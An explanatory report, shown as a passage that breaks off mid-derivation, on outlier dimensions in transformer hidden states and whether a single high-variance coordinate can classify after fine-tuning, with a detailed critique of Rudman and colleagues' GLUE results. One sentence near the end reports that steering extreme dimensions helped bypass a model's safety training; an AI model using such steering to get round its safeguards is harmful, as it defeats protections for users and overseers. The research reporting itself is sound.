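# Outlier dimensions and task-specific information after fine-tuning

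## What are outlier dimensions, and how is a classifier fine-tuned?

Outlier dimensions are a few entries in the internal vectors of a transformer language model whose values vary far more from one input to the next than the other entries do. Much of the early work treated them as a nuisance because they make models fragile and hard to compress. In *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023) trained GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI published in 2019, to sort film reviews into positive and negative. GPT-2 represents each review by 768 numbers, and using all of them it labelled 91.77% of the held-out reviews correctly. A cut-off on the single number with the largest variance labelled 91.69% correctly, a difference of less than one review in the validation set of 872.

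Different papers use the term "outlier dimension" for quite different objects, so it needs a careful definition.

### Hidden states, coordinates and directions

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer outputs one vector per token, called the hidden state. The smallest GPT-2 and the base version of BERT, Google's 2018 model, both have 12 layers and hidden states of 768 numbers. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers.

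Each of these numbers is a coordinate, or dimension. A coordinate keeps the same index for every token of every text, but the index has no meaning outside that one trained model. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) found the outliers at positions 308 and 381 in one public copy of BERT-base, and at other positions in a second copy with the same architecture.

A direction is any weighted combination of coordinates. Given weights w₁, w₂, … w₇₆₈, the value of a hidden state h along that direction is w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₇₆₈h₇₆₈. A coordinate is a direction with one weight equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. A network can store information along any direction, and nearly all directions mix many coordinates, so finding a class label on a single coordinate is a stronger result than finding it along some direction.

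### From language model to classifier

Pretraining teaches BERT to fill in masked words and GPT-2 to predict the next word, but neither task assigns a label to a whole text. To classify a text, practitioners represent it with a single last-layer hidden state, called the sentence embedding. In BERT-type models (encoders), each token's hidden state can draw on every other token, and BERT places a special marker at the start of each input, so practitioners usually use the hidden state of that first token. In GPT-type models (decoders), a token's hidden state can't draw on later tokens. Only the last token's hidden state can reflect the whole text, so practitioners normally use that one. Rudman and colleagues refer to "sentence embeddings" without naming the token.

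A new component, the classification head, takes the sentence embedding h as input. In its simplest form, it has one weight vector and one constant per class, and it computes the class scores s₀ = w₀·h + b₀ and s₁ = w₁·h + b₁. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, with p₁ = exp(s₁) / (exp(s₀) + exp(s₁)). Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for each example is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct class. The loss is 0.105 when p = 0.9, 0.693 for an even guess, and 2.303 for a confident mistake with p = 0.1.

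In full fine-tuning, gradient descent adjusts every weight in the model to lower this loss, so the hidden states change along with the head. Rudman and colleagues trained GPT-2 for three passes over the data in batches of 32, or about 6,300 small updates for the film reviews. Leaving the transformer layers unchanged takes less compute but usually lowers accuracy. When Zhang, Liu and Shao froze the encoder layers of BERT-base in *Fine-tuning Happens in Tiny Subspaces* (2023), its score on a question-answering task fell from 90.77% to 81.61%.

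A two-class head of this simple kind always reduces the embedding to one number. Its decision depends only on s₁ − s₀, which equals (w₁ − w₀)·h plus a constant: one direction and one threshold. So it is no surprise that some single number carries GPT-2's verdict. The surprise is that a raw coordinate does nearly as well, and that anyone could have picked this coordinate out by its variance without looking at a single label. (Setting the threshold does require labels.)

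### The five test tasks

Most of the direct evidence comes from five tasks in GLUE, a language-understanding benchmark that Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) assembled from existing datasets. Each of the five has two possible answers. The sizes and class shares below come from *Structural Self-Supervised Objectives for Transformers* (2023).

| Task | What the model must decide | Training examples | Validation examples | Larger class |
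|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Is this film review positive or negative? | 67,349 | 872 | 50.9% |
| QNLI | Does this sentence answer this question? | 104,743 | 5,463 | 50.5% |
| RTE | Does the second sentence follow from the first? | 2,490 | 277 | 52.7% |
| MRPC | Do these two sentences mean the same? | 3,668 | 408 | 68.4% |
| QQP | Do these two questions from the website Quora mean the same? | 363,846 | 40,430 | 63.2% |

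The last column is the score of a baseline that ignores the text and always gives the more common answer. An accuracy of 70% is a real but modest achievement on SST-2, but it is barely better than the baseline on MRPC, where Pythia-70M, a small decoder, reaches only 70.71% with all its coordinates. RTE has only 277 validation examples, so the standard error of a score near 60% is about three points, and small differences are mostly noise. Researchers report validation scores because the test labels are not public.

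These scores are a poor measure of what language models can do. *Human vs. Muppet* (2019) already found BERT close to human performance on GLUE, and *SuperGLUE* (2019) introduced a harder benchmark on the grounds that GLUE no longer tracked progress. The tasks are still useful for studying hidden states because models learn them quickly and each answer is a yes or no.

### What counts as an outlier

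This report follows Rudman and colleagues in defining an outlier dimension as a coordinate whose variance over inputs is at least five times the average variance of all coordinates. The variances are computed from the sentence embeddings that the model produces for a set of texts. Each embedding has 768 coordinates, and a coordinate's variance is the average squared distance of its values from their mean over the texts.

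The threshold for an outlier dimension is five times the average variance, and that average includes the dimension's own variance, so a large variance also raises the threshold. If nine of a toy model's ten coordinates have variance 1 and the tenth has variance 11, the average is 2 and the threshold is 10, so the tenth coordinate qualifies. If the tenth has variance 8 instead, the average is 1.7 and the threshold is 8.5, so it doesn't qualify, although its variance is still eight times that of each other coordinate.

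With 768 coordinates this effect is slight. The threshold is then 5/768 of the total variance, about 0.65%, and up to 153 coordinates could pass it at once. The label therefore covers both coordinates with far more variance than the rest and ones that stand out less, which is why the coordinate with the largest variance has its own name, the principal outlier dimension. Before fine-tuning, Rudman and colleagues counted two outlier dimensions in BERT, six in GPT-2 and 35 in Pythia-160M. A set of embeddings with equal variance in every direction is isotropic, and outlier dimensions are one reason why real embeddings are anisotropic.

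A coordinate can have a large typical value without having high variance. A coordinate with values of 100, 101, 99 and 100 on four texts has a mean of 100 and a variance of 0.5, while one with values of −6, 6, −6 and 6 has a mean of 0 and a variance of 36. Only the second varies enough for a threshold to separate the texts clearly into two groups. Some papers nevertheless select outliers by size. *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) counts a coordinate as an outlier if its median activation ranks among the most extreme 1% of all absolute activations in the layer. It distinguishes these coordinates from "massive activations", which are even larger but appear only at particular tokens, such as punctuation marks, and mostly in middle layers.

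Kovaleva and colleagues define outliers by weights instead of activations. Most BERT-type layers end in layer normalisation (LayerNorm), which takes a token's vector, subtracts the average of its coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. They call a coordinate an outlier if both its gain and its bias lie at least three standard deviations from the average in at least half of the layers. (They loosened the rule for RoBERTa, a retrained variant of BERT, and for the large version of BERT.) This criterion is only partly related to variance, because the gain scales a normalised coordinate's variance (a gain of 3 multiplies it by 9) but the bias only shifts its mean. Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, keep a criterion based on weights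 and also require that disabling the dimension lowers accuracy on one GLUE task by at least five times the usual amount. Rudman and colleagues present their five-times-variance rule as following these two papers, but it is a different rule and can pick out different coordinates.

Zhang and colleagues also use the term "outlier dimension", but for a single weight rather than a coordinate of the hidden state. They flatten all the weights of a BERT layer into one list of 7,087,872 entries and call a weight an outlier dimension if fine-tuning within a small subspace changes it by an unusually large amount. Their results therefore provide little evidence about whether one hidden-state coordinate can classify reviews.

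### What these coordinates do before fine-tuning

In pretrained models, the best-supported role for outlier dimensions is related to word frequency. Puccetti and colleagues ran BERT-base over Wikipedia text and compared the size of coordinates 308 and 381 with how often each token occurs in text like BERT's training data. Both coordinates tracked frequency much more closely than random ones did, 308 mainly in the early layers and 381 in the middle. The same coordinates also contribute to a pattern in BERT's attention, the step in which tokens draw information from one another. Many tokens attend to the same few special markers and punctuation marks, and in the example the paper plots, this pattern disappears when the outliers are set to zero.

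Macocco and colleagues studied the last layer of eight decoders with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using each model to predict the next token after each of 50,000 passages. In Pythia-12B, they found that 36 of the 5,120 dimensions were outliers. Setting these to zero reduced accuracy from 43.0% to 34.3% and increased the number of different tokens the model predicted from 7,504 to 11,116. When they kept only the 36 outliers, the model predicted just 195 different tokens, and it predicted "the" 15,272 times.

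A decoder scores each candidate token by multiplying each coordinate of the last hidden state by the matching coordinate of a stored vector for that token, then adding the products. The outlier coordinates stay large on most inputs, and the stored vectors of common words match them, so common words get a near-constant bonus. Even in passages where Pythia-12B correctly predicted a rarer word such as "States", the outliers still raised the score of "the", but the other coordinates together outweighed them. Five of the eight models worked this way. The exceptions were OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, where the outliers contributed almost nothing to the scores of their favoured tokens, and Stable-12B, which had no clearly favoured token.

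Both studies link outliers to word frequency, but the direction of the effect differs. Removing the outliers makes BERT predict common words more often and makes most of the decoders predict them less often. Macocco and colleagues suggest that the model type and the different selection rules may explain the difference. That is plausible, but neither paper includes the comparison needed to settle it.

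The cause of outlier dimensions is not settled. Rudman and colleagues write that the field agrees on uneven token frequency as the cause, but in the same year Zhang and colleagues listed rival explanations, including LayerNorm's gains and the interaction between LayerNorm and the connections that carry hidden states from layer to layer. Puccetti and colleagues themselves found outliers in a transformer trained on images, which word frequency alone does not easily explain.

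None of this has any obvious connection with whether a reviewer liked a film. Fine-tuning a decoder as a classifier also discards the stored token vectors through which these coordinates raised the score of "the", so the principal outlier dimension can no longer have that effect in a sentiment classifier.

### How concentrated variance is in newer models

Variance is also uneven in models newer than GPT-2 and BERT. Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*, measured it in eight open models of the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The top coordinate held about 9% of the total variance on average, ranging from 1% to 17% across models, and the top five together held about 19%, ranging from 4% to 31%. They call this concentration moderate, but it is far above the five-times threshold. In a model with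 4,096 coordinates, an even split would give each 0.024%, so 9% is almost 370 times the average. These figures describe variance across tokens in models not fine-tuned for classification, and they may not carry over to sentence embeddings.

Results for the middle layers depend on the method. Chakraborty and colleagues report that nearly all variance there lies along a single direction in each of the eight models. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, find such a collapse in GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, but only a gradual narrowing in Llama. They took hidden states from chosen words in a sentence, whereas Chakraborty and colleagues pooled tokens across whole prompts, and a few tokens with massive activations could explain the difference. The largest activations reach about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B but stay around 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B.

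### Contains, uses, created

When a paper says that an outlier dimension "encodes" a task, it may be making any of three claims, and they need different evidence.

One claim is that the class can be predicted well from this coordinate's value alone. A threshold test is enough to show this, and the GPT-2 result is evidence for this specific claim.

Another claim is that the model uses the coordinate, so that changing its value changes the predicted label. A threshold on the coordinate can classify well even if this claim is false, because the classification head could give the coordinate a weight of zero and take the same information from forty others. In a related result, Li and Subramani found that simple classifiers could read grammatical features such as tense from the hidden states at almost every depth, but adding a vector to the hidden state to change the feature worked less well in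 strongly compressed middle layers, even as judged by those same classifiers. To test whether a model uses a coordinate, researchers intervene on it, most often by ablation, which means setting the coordinate or its weights to zero or to an average. Kovaleva and colleagues did this in BERT and saw large drops in performance, though an intervention that disturbs every layer can do harm for reasons unrelated to the label.

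Testing the remaining claim, that fine-tuning created the class information, requires a careful comparison with the pretrained model. The information may already have been present in another direction, in which case fine-tuning only moved it onto a coordinate that already varied a lot. The accuracy of a threshold after training would be the same whether fine-tuning created the information or moved it.

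## What does fine-tuning do to outlier dimensions, and how well does one classify alone?

The GPT-2 sentiment result is one of 40 such comparisons. Rudman and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on each of five GLUE tasks, using four random seeds for each combination, for a total of 160 training runs. A seed fixes the random choices in a run, such as the starting weights of the classification head and the order of the training examples. The four encoders are BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT (a compact variant of BERT that reuses the same weights in every layer) and DistilBERT (a smaller model trained to imitate BERT). The four decoders are GPT-2 and the 70, 160 and 410 million parameter versions of Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI.

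They chose each model's training settings using only QNLI, testing them on a held-out 5% of its training data, and kept those settings for the other four tasks. The validation sets were therefore not used for tuning. However, the settings suit a large dataset better than a small one. Two passes in batches of 32 gave BERT about 6,500 updates on QNLI but only about 156 on RTE, which may partly explain why it reached just 61.01% on RTE.

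### Changes in variance

After each run, they computed each coordinate's variance over the validation set's sentence embeddings. The table shows the variance of the principal outlier dimension, averaged over tasks, and the number of outlier dimensions.

| Model | Largest variance, pretrained | Largest variance, fine-tuned | Outliers, pretrained | Outliers, fine-tuned (all runs pooled) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
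| BERT | 0.10 | 4.87 | 2 | 62 |
| ALBERT | 3.74 | 9.30 | 3 | 60 |
| DistilBERT | 0.04 | 4.68 | 3 | 25 |
| RoBERTa | 0.02 | 13.45 | 4 | 64 |
| GPT-2 | 619.18 | 3,511.82 | 6 | 8 |
| Pythia-70M | 13.49 | 61.54 | 2 | 4 |
| Pythia-160M | 32.71 | 9.85 | 35 | 27 |
| Pythia-410M | 12.15 | 6.48 | 11 | 129 |

Fine-tuning raised the largest variance of any dimension in six of the eight models. It grew about 49-fold in BERT, several hundredfold in RoBERTa and nearly sixfold in GPT-2. It fell to less than a third of its former value in Pythia-160M and to about half in Pythia-410M, so the effect differed even among decoders of similar design.

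A larger variance also doesn't by itself make a coordinate more of an outlier, because the definition compares it with the average variance. If fine-tuning multiplied the variance of every coordinate in BERT by 49, the largest would rise from 0.10 to 4.9, but the same coordinates would be outliers. Checking whether variance became more concentrated also requires the average variance before and after training, which the paper's table of variances doesn't include.

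In GPT-2, the average values of the outlier dimensions fell after fine-tuning, while their variances rose. This makes sense because the new task is classification, which needs values that differ between inputs.

The last column of the table counts the different coordinates that qualified as outlier dimensions in at least one of a model's fine-tuning runs, so it can be much larger than the number in any one fine-tuned model. BERT has 2 outlier dimensions before fine-tuning and a pooled count of 62 across its 20 runs. If every run had the same two outliers plus three of its own, the pooled count would be 2 + 20 × 3 = 62, but each fine-tuned model would have only five. The paper's wording could also mean that 62 coordinates qualified in all 20 runs, but the Pythia-160M results rule that out, because that model's count is 27 even though none of its coordinates qualified in more than 70% of the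 runs.

The pretrained counts pool far less variation, because the pretrained weights are the same for every seed. The two columns therefore aren't comparable, and testing the claim that fine-tuning increases the number of outliers requires counts for individual runs. According to the paper's main text, the Pythia models also have far fewer outliers than the encoders, but the count for Pythia-410M is the highest of all.

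### Which coordinates stay outliers

Rudman and colleagues conclude that outlier dimensions from pretraining remain outliers after fine-tuning, regardless of the task or random seed. Their evidence is good for some models. In GPT-2, the pretrained model's top three outliers all persisted, and only eight different dimensions were outliers in any of the 20 runs. GPT-2 and RoBERTa each have dimensions that were outliers in every run. BERT and DistilBERT share their four most common outlier dimensions, probably because DistilBERT's developers initialized it with a selection of BERT's layers.

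The conclusion is too strong for Pythia. In Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, no dimension was an outlier in more than 14 of the 20 runs. Pythia-160M had 35 outliers before fine-tuning, but only 27 dimensions were outliers in any run afterwards, so at least eight of the original outliers never reappeared.

Persistence across seeds is less surprising given that all 20 runs of a model start from the same pretrained weights and fine-tuning changes those weights in small steps. A coordinate that starts with an unusually large variance will often keep it. Comparing these runs does not test whether a newly pretrained copy of the model would have outliers at the same positions, and the two public copies of BERT-base already show that it may not.

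Work on larger models gives similar results for instruction tuning. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) compares LLaMA2-7B and Mistral-7B with their developers' instruction-tuned versions and finds outliers in nearly the same places and of nearly the same size. It infers that outliers come from the transformer architecture. The comparison can't establish this, because the instruction-tuned models started from the pretrained weights and would keep outliers whatever their cause.

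*Quaff* (2025), which proposes a more efficient way to fine-tune compressed models, tracked which channels (coordinates of the vectors inside a layer) were outliers during training. It marked 5% of the channels in Phi3-3.8B as outliers before fine-tuning on instruction data. At later training steps, more than 90% of the outlier channels were among those marked, compared with the 5% that a random selection would catch. But the method updates only a small part of the model, which makes the outliers more likely to stay in place. An instruction-following model also still predicts the next word, so its outliers can keep favouring common words, which a classifier doesn't need to do.

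### The threshold rule

To see whether a persistent outlier carries the class, Rudman and colleagues looked for the best cut-off on the principal outlier dimension of each fine-tuned model. The procedure has four steps:

1. Compute the sentence embeddings of 500 training texts, find the coordinate with the largest variance, and record its mean μ.
2. Try 201 cut-offs of the form μ + ε, where ε runs from −50 to 50 in steps of 0.5. Give a text label 1 if its value on the coordinate is above the cut-off and label 0 otherwise, and measure the accuracy on training data.
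3. If the accuracy is below 50%, swap the two labels.
4. Keep the cut-off and labelling with the highest training accuracy, and apply them unchanged to the validation set.

Suppose the coordinate has a mean of 10, with values near 60 for positive reviews and near −40 for negative ones. A cut-off at the mean (ε = 0) then separates the classes, as does any other cut-off in the gap between them. If negative reviews have the high values instead, step 3 swaps the labels. Fitting the rule sets only a cut-off and an orientation, which leaves little room to overfit.

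The table below gives the percentage validation accuracy of the whole model and of the single coordinate, averaged over the four seeds. The last row is the score for always giving the more common answer.

| Model | SST-2 | QNLI | RTE | MRPC | QQP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 91.86 / 77.58 | 90.11 / 69.69 | 61.01 / 55.60 | 84.80 / 76.04 | 90.13 / 68.27 |
| ALBERT | 91.90 / 84.32 | 91.28 / 88.16 | 66.70 / 63.09 | 87.01 / 79.72 | 90.01 / 85.37 |
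| DistilBERT | 90.14 / 54.39 | 86.48 / 66.12 | 55.14 / 52.44 | 81.56 / 75.06 | 89.12 / 71.70 |
| RoBERTa | 94.35 / 63.85 | 92.78 / 59.69 | 76.56 / 70.31 | 86.15 / 80.70 | 90.99 / 81.53 |
| GPT-2 | 91.77 / 91.69 | 87.80 / 85.90 | 61.64 / 59.74 | 78.92 / 74.08 | 89.38 / 86.91 |
| Pythia-70M | 87.30 / 72.62 | 80.14 / 62.93 | 55.14 / 53.97 | 70.71 / 68.75 | 86.88 / 70.93 |
| Pythia-160M | 89.25 / 86.64 | 85.41 / 82.87 | 61.82 / 50.00 | 74.69 / 68.26 | 89.12 / 85.77 |
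| Pythia-410M | 94.53 / 92.19 | 91.41 / 91.41 | 71.88 / 47.66 | 79.68 / 63.28 | 85.94 / 80.47 |
| More common answer | 50.9 | 50.5 | 52.7 | 68.4 | 63.2 |

The paper summarises each model by its relative loss, the drop in accuracy divided by the whole model's accuracy. The average relative loss is 2.85% for GPT-2 and 19.23% for RoBERTa. The average drops in accuracy are 2.2 and 17.0 points.

Relative loss can make a weak coordinate look better than it is, because always guessing the more common class already scores 50% or more. On MRPC, GPT-2's single coordinate has a relative loss of only 6.13%, but always answering "same meaning" scores 68.4%. The whole model beats that baseline by 10.5 points and the coordinate beats it by 5.7, which is 54% of the model's improvement. By the same calculation, which is not in the paper, GPT-2's coordinate achieves 99.8% of the improvement on SST-2, 95% on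 QNLI, 91% on QQP and 79% on RTE. RoBERTa's coordinate achieves 30% on SST-2, 22% on QNLI and 66% on QQP.

Five of the 40 single-coordinate scores are lower than the score from always guessing the more common answer. DistilBERT falls short by a fraction of a point on RTE, and the two larger Pythia models fall short on both RTE and MRPC. In these cases, the threshold rule did not generalize to the validation data.

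Rudman and colleagues conclude that the principal outlier dimension alone is enough to do the tasks in GPT-2, ALBERT, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, but too weak in the other four models. This is a fair summary for GPT-2 and ALBERT, but for the two Pythia models it holds only on SST-2, QNLI and QQP. The two groups don't divide by model type, since the first includes ALBERT, an encoder, and the second includes Pythia-70M, a decoder. Rudman and colleagues do not establish why the models differ.

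### The best coordinate is often a different one

Another coordinate can classify well even when the principal outlier dimension scores poorly. The paper's second test applied the same threshold rule to every coordinate of the sentence embedding. For BERT on QNLI, the coordinate with the largest variance scored 69.69%, a relative loss of 22.66%, while the coordinate with the fifth-largest variance had a relative loss of only 0.56%.

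The next table compares the highest-variance coordinate with the best coordinate on QNLI. The last column gives the best coordinate's variance percentile, where the 99th percentile means that 99% of the coordinates vary less.

| Model | Whole model | Top-variance coordinate | Best coordinate | Variance percentile of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.11 | 69.69 | 89.66 | 99 |
| ALBERT | 91.28 | 88.16 | 90.23 | 99 |
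| DistilBERT | 86.48 | 66.12 | 82.65 | 98 |
| RoBERTa | 92.78 | 59.69 | 91.84 | 94 |
| GPT-2 | 87.80 | 85.90 | 85.73 | 99 |
| Pythia-70M | 80.14 | 62.93 | 67.46 | 56 |
| Pythia-160M | 85.41 | 82.87 | 85.00 | 99 |
| Pythia-410M | 91.41 | 91.41 | 93.75 | 92 |

The result changes most for RoBERTa, whose principal outlier dimension was among the worst in the first test but whose best coordinate performs within a point of the full model. On SST-2, DistilBERT's accuracy rises from 54.39% with the principal outlier dimension to 89.42% with the best coordinate. Averaged over the five tasks, the best coordinate performs less than about 5% below the full model in every case except Pythia-70M, where the drop is 10.27%.

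Rudman and colleagues report a strong correlation between a coordinate's variance and its accuracy for nearly every model on SST-2, QNLI and QQP. On RTE the correlation is mild for BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa and weaker still for DistilBERT and the Pythia models. The relationship is erratic for models that barely learned a task. The most accurate coordinate of Pythia-160M on RTE is at the 19th percentile of variance, and that of Pythia-70M on MRPC is at the 13th.

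Pythia-70M on QNLI is the clearest counterexample in the study because it learned the task without putting most of the class information on any one coordinate. The whole model scores 80.14%, almost 30 points above what always giving the more common answer would score, so poor learning doesn't explain why its best coordinate reaches only 67.46%. That coordinate also has a fairly ordinary variance. The model must combine several coordinates to get its score.

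The best coordinate is not always an outlier dimension. For RoBERTa on QQP, its variance percentile averages 90 over four runs, so in at least one run about 76 coordinates must have varied as much or more. Only 64 of RoBERTa's coordinates ever qualified as outliers in any run, so the best coordinate in that run was not an outlier. "High-variance coordinate" therefore describes the RoBERTa result better than "outlier dimension".

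An earlier study, *Emergent Properties of Finetuned Language Representation Models* (2019), had already found single coordinates that could classify. It fine-tuned BERT on IMDB, another collection of positive and negative film reviews. A linear classifier given one coordinate of the first token's hidden state did as well as one given all 768. About 7% of the coordinates (some 54) were each more than 93% accurate alone, and exactly one exceeded 93.6%. Dozens of coordinates therefore carried nearly the same information, and the best was only slightly more accurate than the others in this group. That study selected coordinates by accuracy. Rudman and colleagues added the link with variance, which makes it possible to guess which coordinates to try before seeing any labels.

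### Does the grid of cut-offs favour high variance?

The step size is 0.5 for every coordinate, although the coordinates have very different scales. The paper does not discuss this, and the calculations here are not from the paper.

GPT-2's principal outlier dimension has an average variance of 3,511.82 after fine-tuning, or a standard deviation of about 59. Cut-offs between −50 and 50 reach only 0.84 standard deviations to either side of the mean, but that is probably wide enough. If the two classes formed tight groups in the proportions of MRPC, 68 to 32, a standard deviation of 59 would put the groups about 127 units apart. The point halfway between them would be about 23 units from the mean, well within the range.

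Coordinates with little variance have the opposite problem. For a coordinate with a standard deviation of 0.3, one step is 1.7 standard deviations, so the rule has hardly any useful cut-offs other than the mean. This lowers accuracy only slightly if the classes are equally common and their values have similar spreads, because the mean is then close to the best cut-off. The loss is greater if one class is larger.

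A made-up example shows how much a coordinate's scale can affect its measured accuracy. The two classes have the same proportions as in QQP, 63.2% to 36.8%, and their values follow two bell curves of equal width with centres 0.4 apart. The overall standard deviation is 0.3. The ideal cut-off is 0.12 from the mean and gives an accuracy of 81.9%, but the grid has no cut-off there. Its best option is the mean itself, which gives 78.5%. Multiplying every value by 200 leaves the information in the coordinate unchanged but moves the ideal cut-off to about 25 units from the mean. The grid has a cut-off almost exactly there, so the accuracy rises to 81.9%.

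The grid of cut-offs can therefore create part of the correlation between variance and accuracy on QQP and MRPC. It can't explain much of the correlation on QNLI, where the classes are equally common in the training data, or why RoBERTa's best coordinate beats its highest-variance one by 32 points. A rerun that measured cut-offs in standard deviations, or tried every gap between neighbouring training values, would remove the problem and would take little computation.

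### How did the authors choose the best coordinate?

Picking the best of 768 coordinates can produce a good score by luck. If the choice uses the same data as the final score, the reported accuracy includes that luck. The paper states that the cut-offs come from training data but not which data determined the best coordinate.

On a small task the effect could be large. On RTE, a coordinate with no class information would score 50% on average, with a standard error of three points. The best of 768 such coordinates, if their errors were independent, would typically score between 59% and 60%. Real coordinates are correlated, which lowers this figure, but a best score around 60% on RTE is still weak evidence of class information unless the coordinate was chosen using training data. On QNLI, which has 5,463 examples, the standard error of a score near 90% is 0.4 points, and the best of 768 coordinates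 would gain little more than one point by luck. Luck therefore doesn't explain BERT's increase from 69.69% to 89.66%.

In six of the 40 cases, the reported "maximum" for the best coordinate is lower than the score of the principal outlier dimension. This is an indirect clue to what the authors did, since the principal outlier dimension is one of the candidates and the best coordinate should do at least as well. On SST-2, GPT-2's best coordinate scores 91.43%, while its principal outlier dimension scores 91.69%. The other five cases are GPT-2 on QNLI, DistilBERT on MRPC, Pythia-70M on MRPC and QQP, and Pythia-160M on QQP.

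This could happen if Rudman and colleagues chose the best coordinate on training data and scored it on validation data, because the coordinate that scores highest on one set may not on the other. In that case there is no selection bias. It could also happen if they averaged each coordinate's scores over the four seeds before taking the maximum, because the principal outlier dimension can have a different index in each run, whereas the averaged "best" coordinate must have the same index in all four. Small differences between the two sets of scores mean little until someone settles the question by checking the code or rerunning the experiment.

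### Can one coordinate beat the whole model?

In seven of the 40 cases, the best single coordinate scored higher than the whole model with its classification head. The paper highlights three of them: RoBERTa on RTE (a relative gain of 4.09%), Pythia-410M on QQP (4.54%), and Pythia-410M on QNLI (2.56%).

All three seem to rest on very few examples. Every Pythia-410M score is a multiple of 1/128, allowing for rounding. Its 91.41% on QNLI is 117/128, and its 94.53% on SST-2 is 121/128. RoBERTa's RTE scores follow the same pattern. Averages over four runs on the full RTE validation set would be multiples of 1/1,108, and for the larger tasks the steps between possible scores would be even smaller. The simplest explanation is that each of these scores comes from 128 predictions in total. One batch of 32 examples for each of the four seeds would give that total for Pythia-410M. The paper doesn't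 mention a smaller sample, and RoBERTa's batch size was 64, so this is a guess.

The standard error of an accuracy p over n independent examples is √(p(1 − p)/n). With n = 128, the three comparisons look like this:

| Case | Whole model | Best coordinate | Gain in examples | Gain in points | Standard error of the whole model's score, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, RTE | 98/128 | 102/128 | 4 | 3.1 | 3.7 |
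| Pythia-410M, QQP | 110/128 | 115/128 | 5 | 3.9 | 3.1 |
| Pythia-410M, QNLI | 117/128 | 120/128 | 3 | 2.3 | 2.5 |

Each gain is roughly one standard error, without correcting for the choice of the best coordinate out of 768 or more. The uncertainty of the difference depends on how often the coordinate and the model disagree, which the paper doesn't report, but three to five examples are too few for a firm conclusion. The other four gains, for BERT, ALBERT, DistilBERT and Pythia-70M on RTE, are all below one point, while the standard error for the full RTE validation set is about three points. So there is no good evidence that a single coordinate outperforms the full embedding.

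The small sample also weakens the ordinary results for Pythia-410M. Its principal outlier dimension appears to lose no accuracy on QNLI, but both scores are 117 out of 128, and a true difference of two or three points could easily go undetected. The results for GPT-2 and ALBERT don't show this pattern.

### What the threshold test leaves out

Rudman and colleagues presented the study at EMNLP, a conference on language processing, in December 2023. In the abstract, they claim that the value on one outlier dimension "drives downstream model decisions". The threshold test shows only that the value predicts the label, and they report no ablation to test whether it causes the model's decisions.

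They also don't report the threshold accuracy of the same dimensions before fine-tuning. GPT-2's principal outlier dimension already had a variance of 619 in the pretrained model, and a threshold on it may have scored 50% or 70% on film reviews. Without this number, we can't tell how much fine-tuning contributed to the 91.69% accuracy measured afterward.

The paper tests only the raw coordinates. Testing random weighted combinations of them would also have been useful, because if one classified reviews as well as the best coordinates do, the coordinates would not be special. The paper also scores every rule on validation data from the same source as the training data, so the results don't show whether a cut-off learned from one collection of reviews would work on another.

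The paper also concludes from the persistence of outliers that the low-dimensional subspaces a model learns for different tasks are highly similar, but its data support a weaker claim. A coordinate can have high variance on both sentiment and paraphrase tasks while carrying information about the class in only one of them. Even if it carries that information in both, each task had its own fine-tuned copy of the model, and the two copies may compute quite different things at that coordinate. Showing that the subspaces match would require comparing the class signals themselves.

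### More classes and larger models

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of the threshold test on these tasks or extended it to fine-tuned classifiers with billions of parameters. The nearest follow-up from the original group may be a 2025 master's thesis on using outliers to guide fine-tuning, which Rudman lists among his supervised work. Rudman and colleagues say their study is limited to two-class tasks and small models. They expect outlier dimensions to matter in larger models too, because they persist in GPT-2, which is a decoder like most of the largest language models. This argument is weak because the Pythia models are also decoders, and their outliers persist least.

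*Emergent Properties of Finetuned Language Representation Models*, the 2019 study of BERT, remains the most direct evidence for more than two classes. It also fine-tuned BERT on AG-news, a set of news articles in four topics, and found that the best single coordinate separated the classes strongly. One cut-off can divide texts into only two groups, so the test used a softmax classifier instead. Given a single input x, this classifier computes a score wₖx + bₖ for each class k and picks the class with the highest score. Each score is a straight line in x, and lines with different slopes can be highest over different ranges of x. One coordinate can therefore distinguish four topics if each occupies its own range of values. The study also suggests that the embeddings after fine-tuning lie close to a surface whose number of dimensions approaches the number of classes. It doesn't report whether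 its best coordinates had high variance.

In a recent paper on larger models, *On the Analysis and Distillation of Emergent Outlier Properties*, Zhao, Singh and colleagues extended earlier findings about outlier dimensions to instruction-following and encoder-decoder models. They also studied how to transfer the knowledge in these dimensions to a smaller model.

*Embracing Anisotropy* (2026) comes closest to finding task information. Without any training, it selects dimensions with extreme values and finds that they respond to numbers and symbols or to a particular field's vocabulary. Changing only these dimensions during text generation was more effective than changing all dimensions at steering a model towards a new subject area or bypassing its safety training. This makes it plausible that extreme dimensions in large models carry meaning that a classifier could use. But responding to a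 field's vocabulary is much easier than judging whether two questions mean the same thing. The direct evidence that fine-tuning puts such a judgement on a single high-variance dimension still comes from models with fewer than half a billion parameters.

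## Why do high-variance coordinates separate the classes?

The variance of a coordinate is computed without class labels, so its correlation with accuracy after fine-tuning needs an explanation. A coordinate can vary because its typical value differs between classes or because its value differs among texts of the same class. Only the variation between classes helps a threshold rule tell them apart.

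### Splitting the variance in two

Take a task with two equally common classes. On a given coordinate, the texts of one class average m + δ and those of the other average m − δ, where m is the overall mean. Within each class, the values have a standard deviation of σ. A text's value is then m + yδ + e, where y is +1 or −1 depending on its class and e is its deviation from the class average. The variance is the average of (yδ + e)² = δ² + 2yδe + e². The middle term averages to zero because the deviations cancel out within each class, which leaves:

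variance = δ² + σ²

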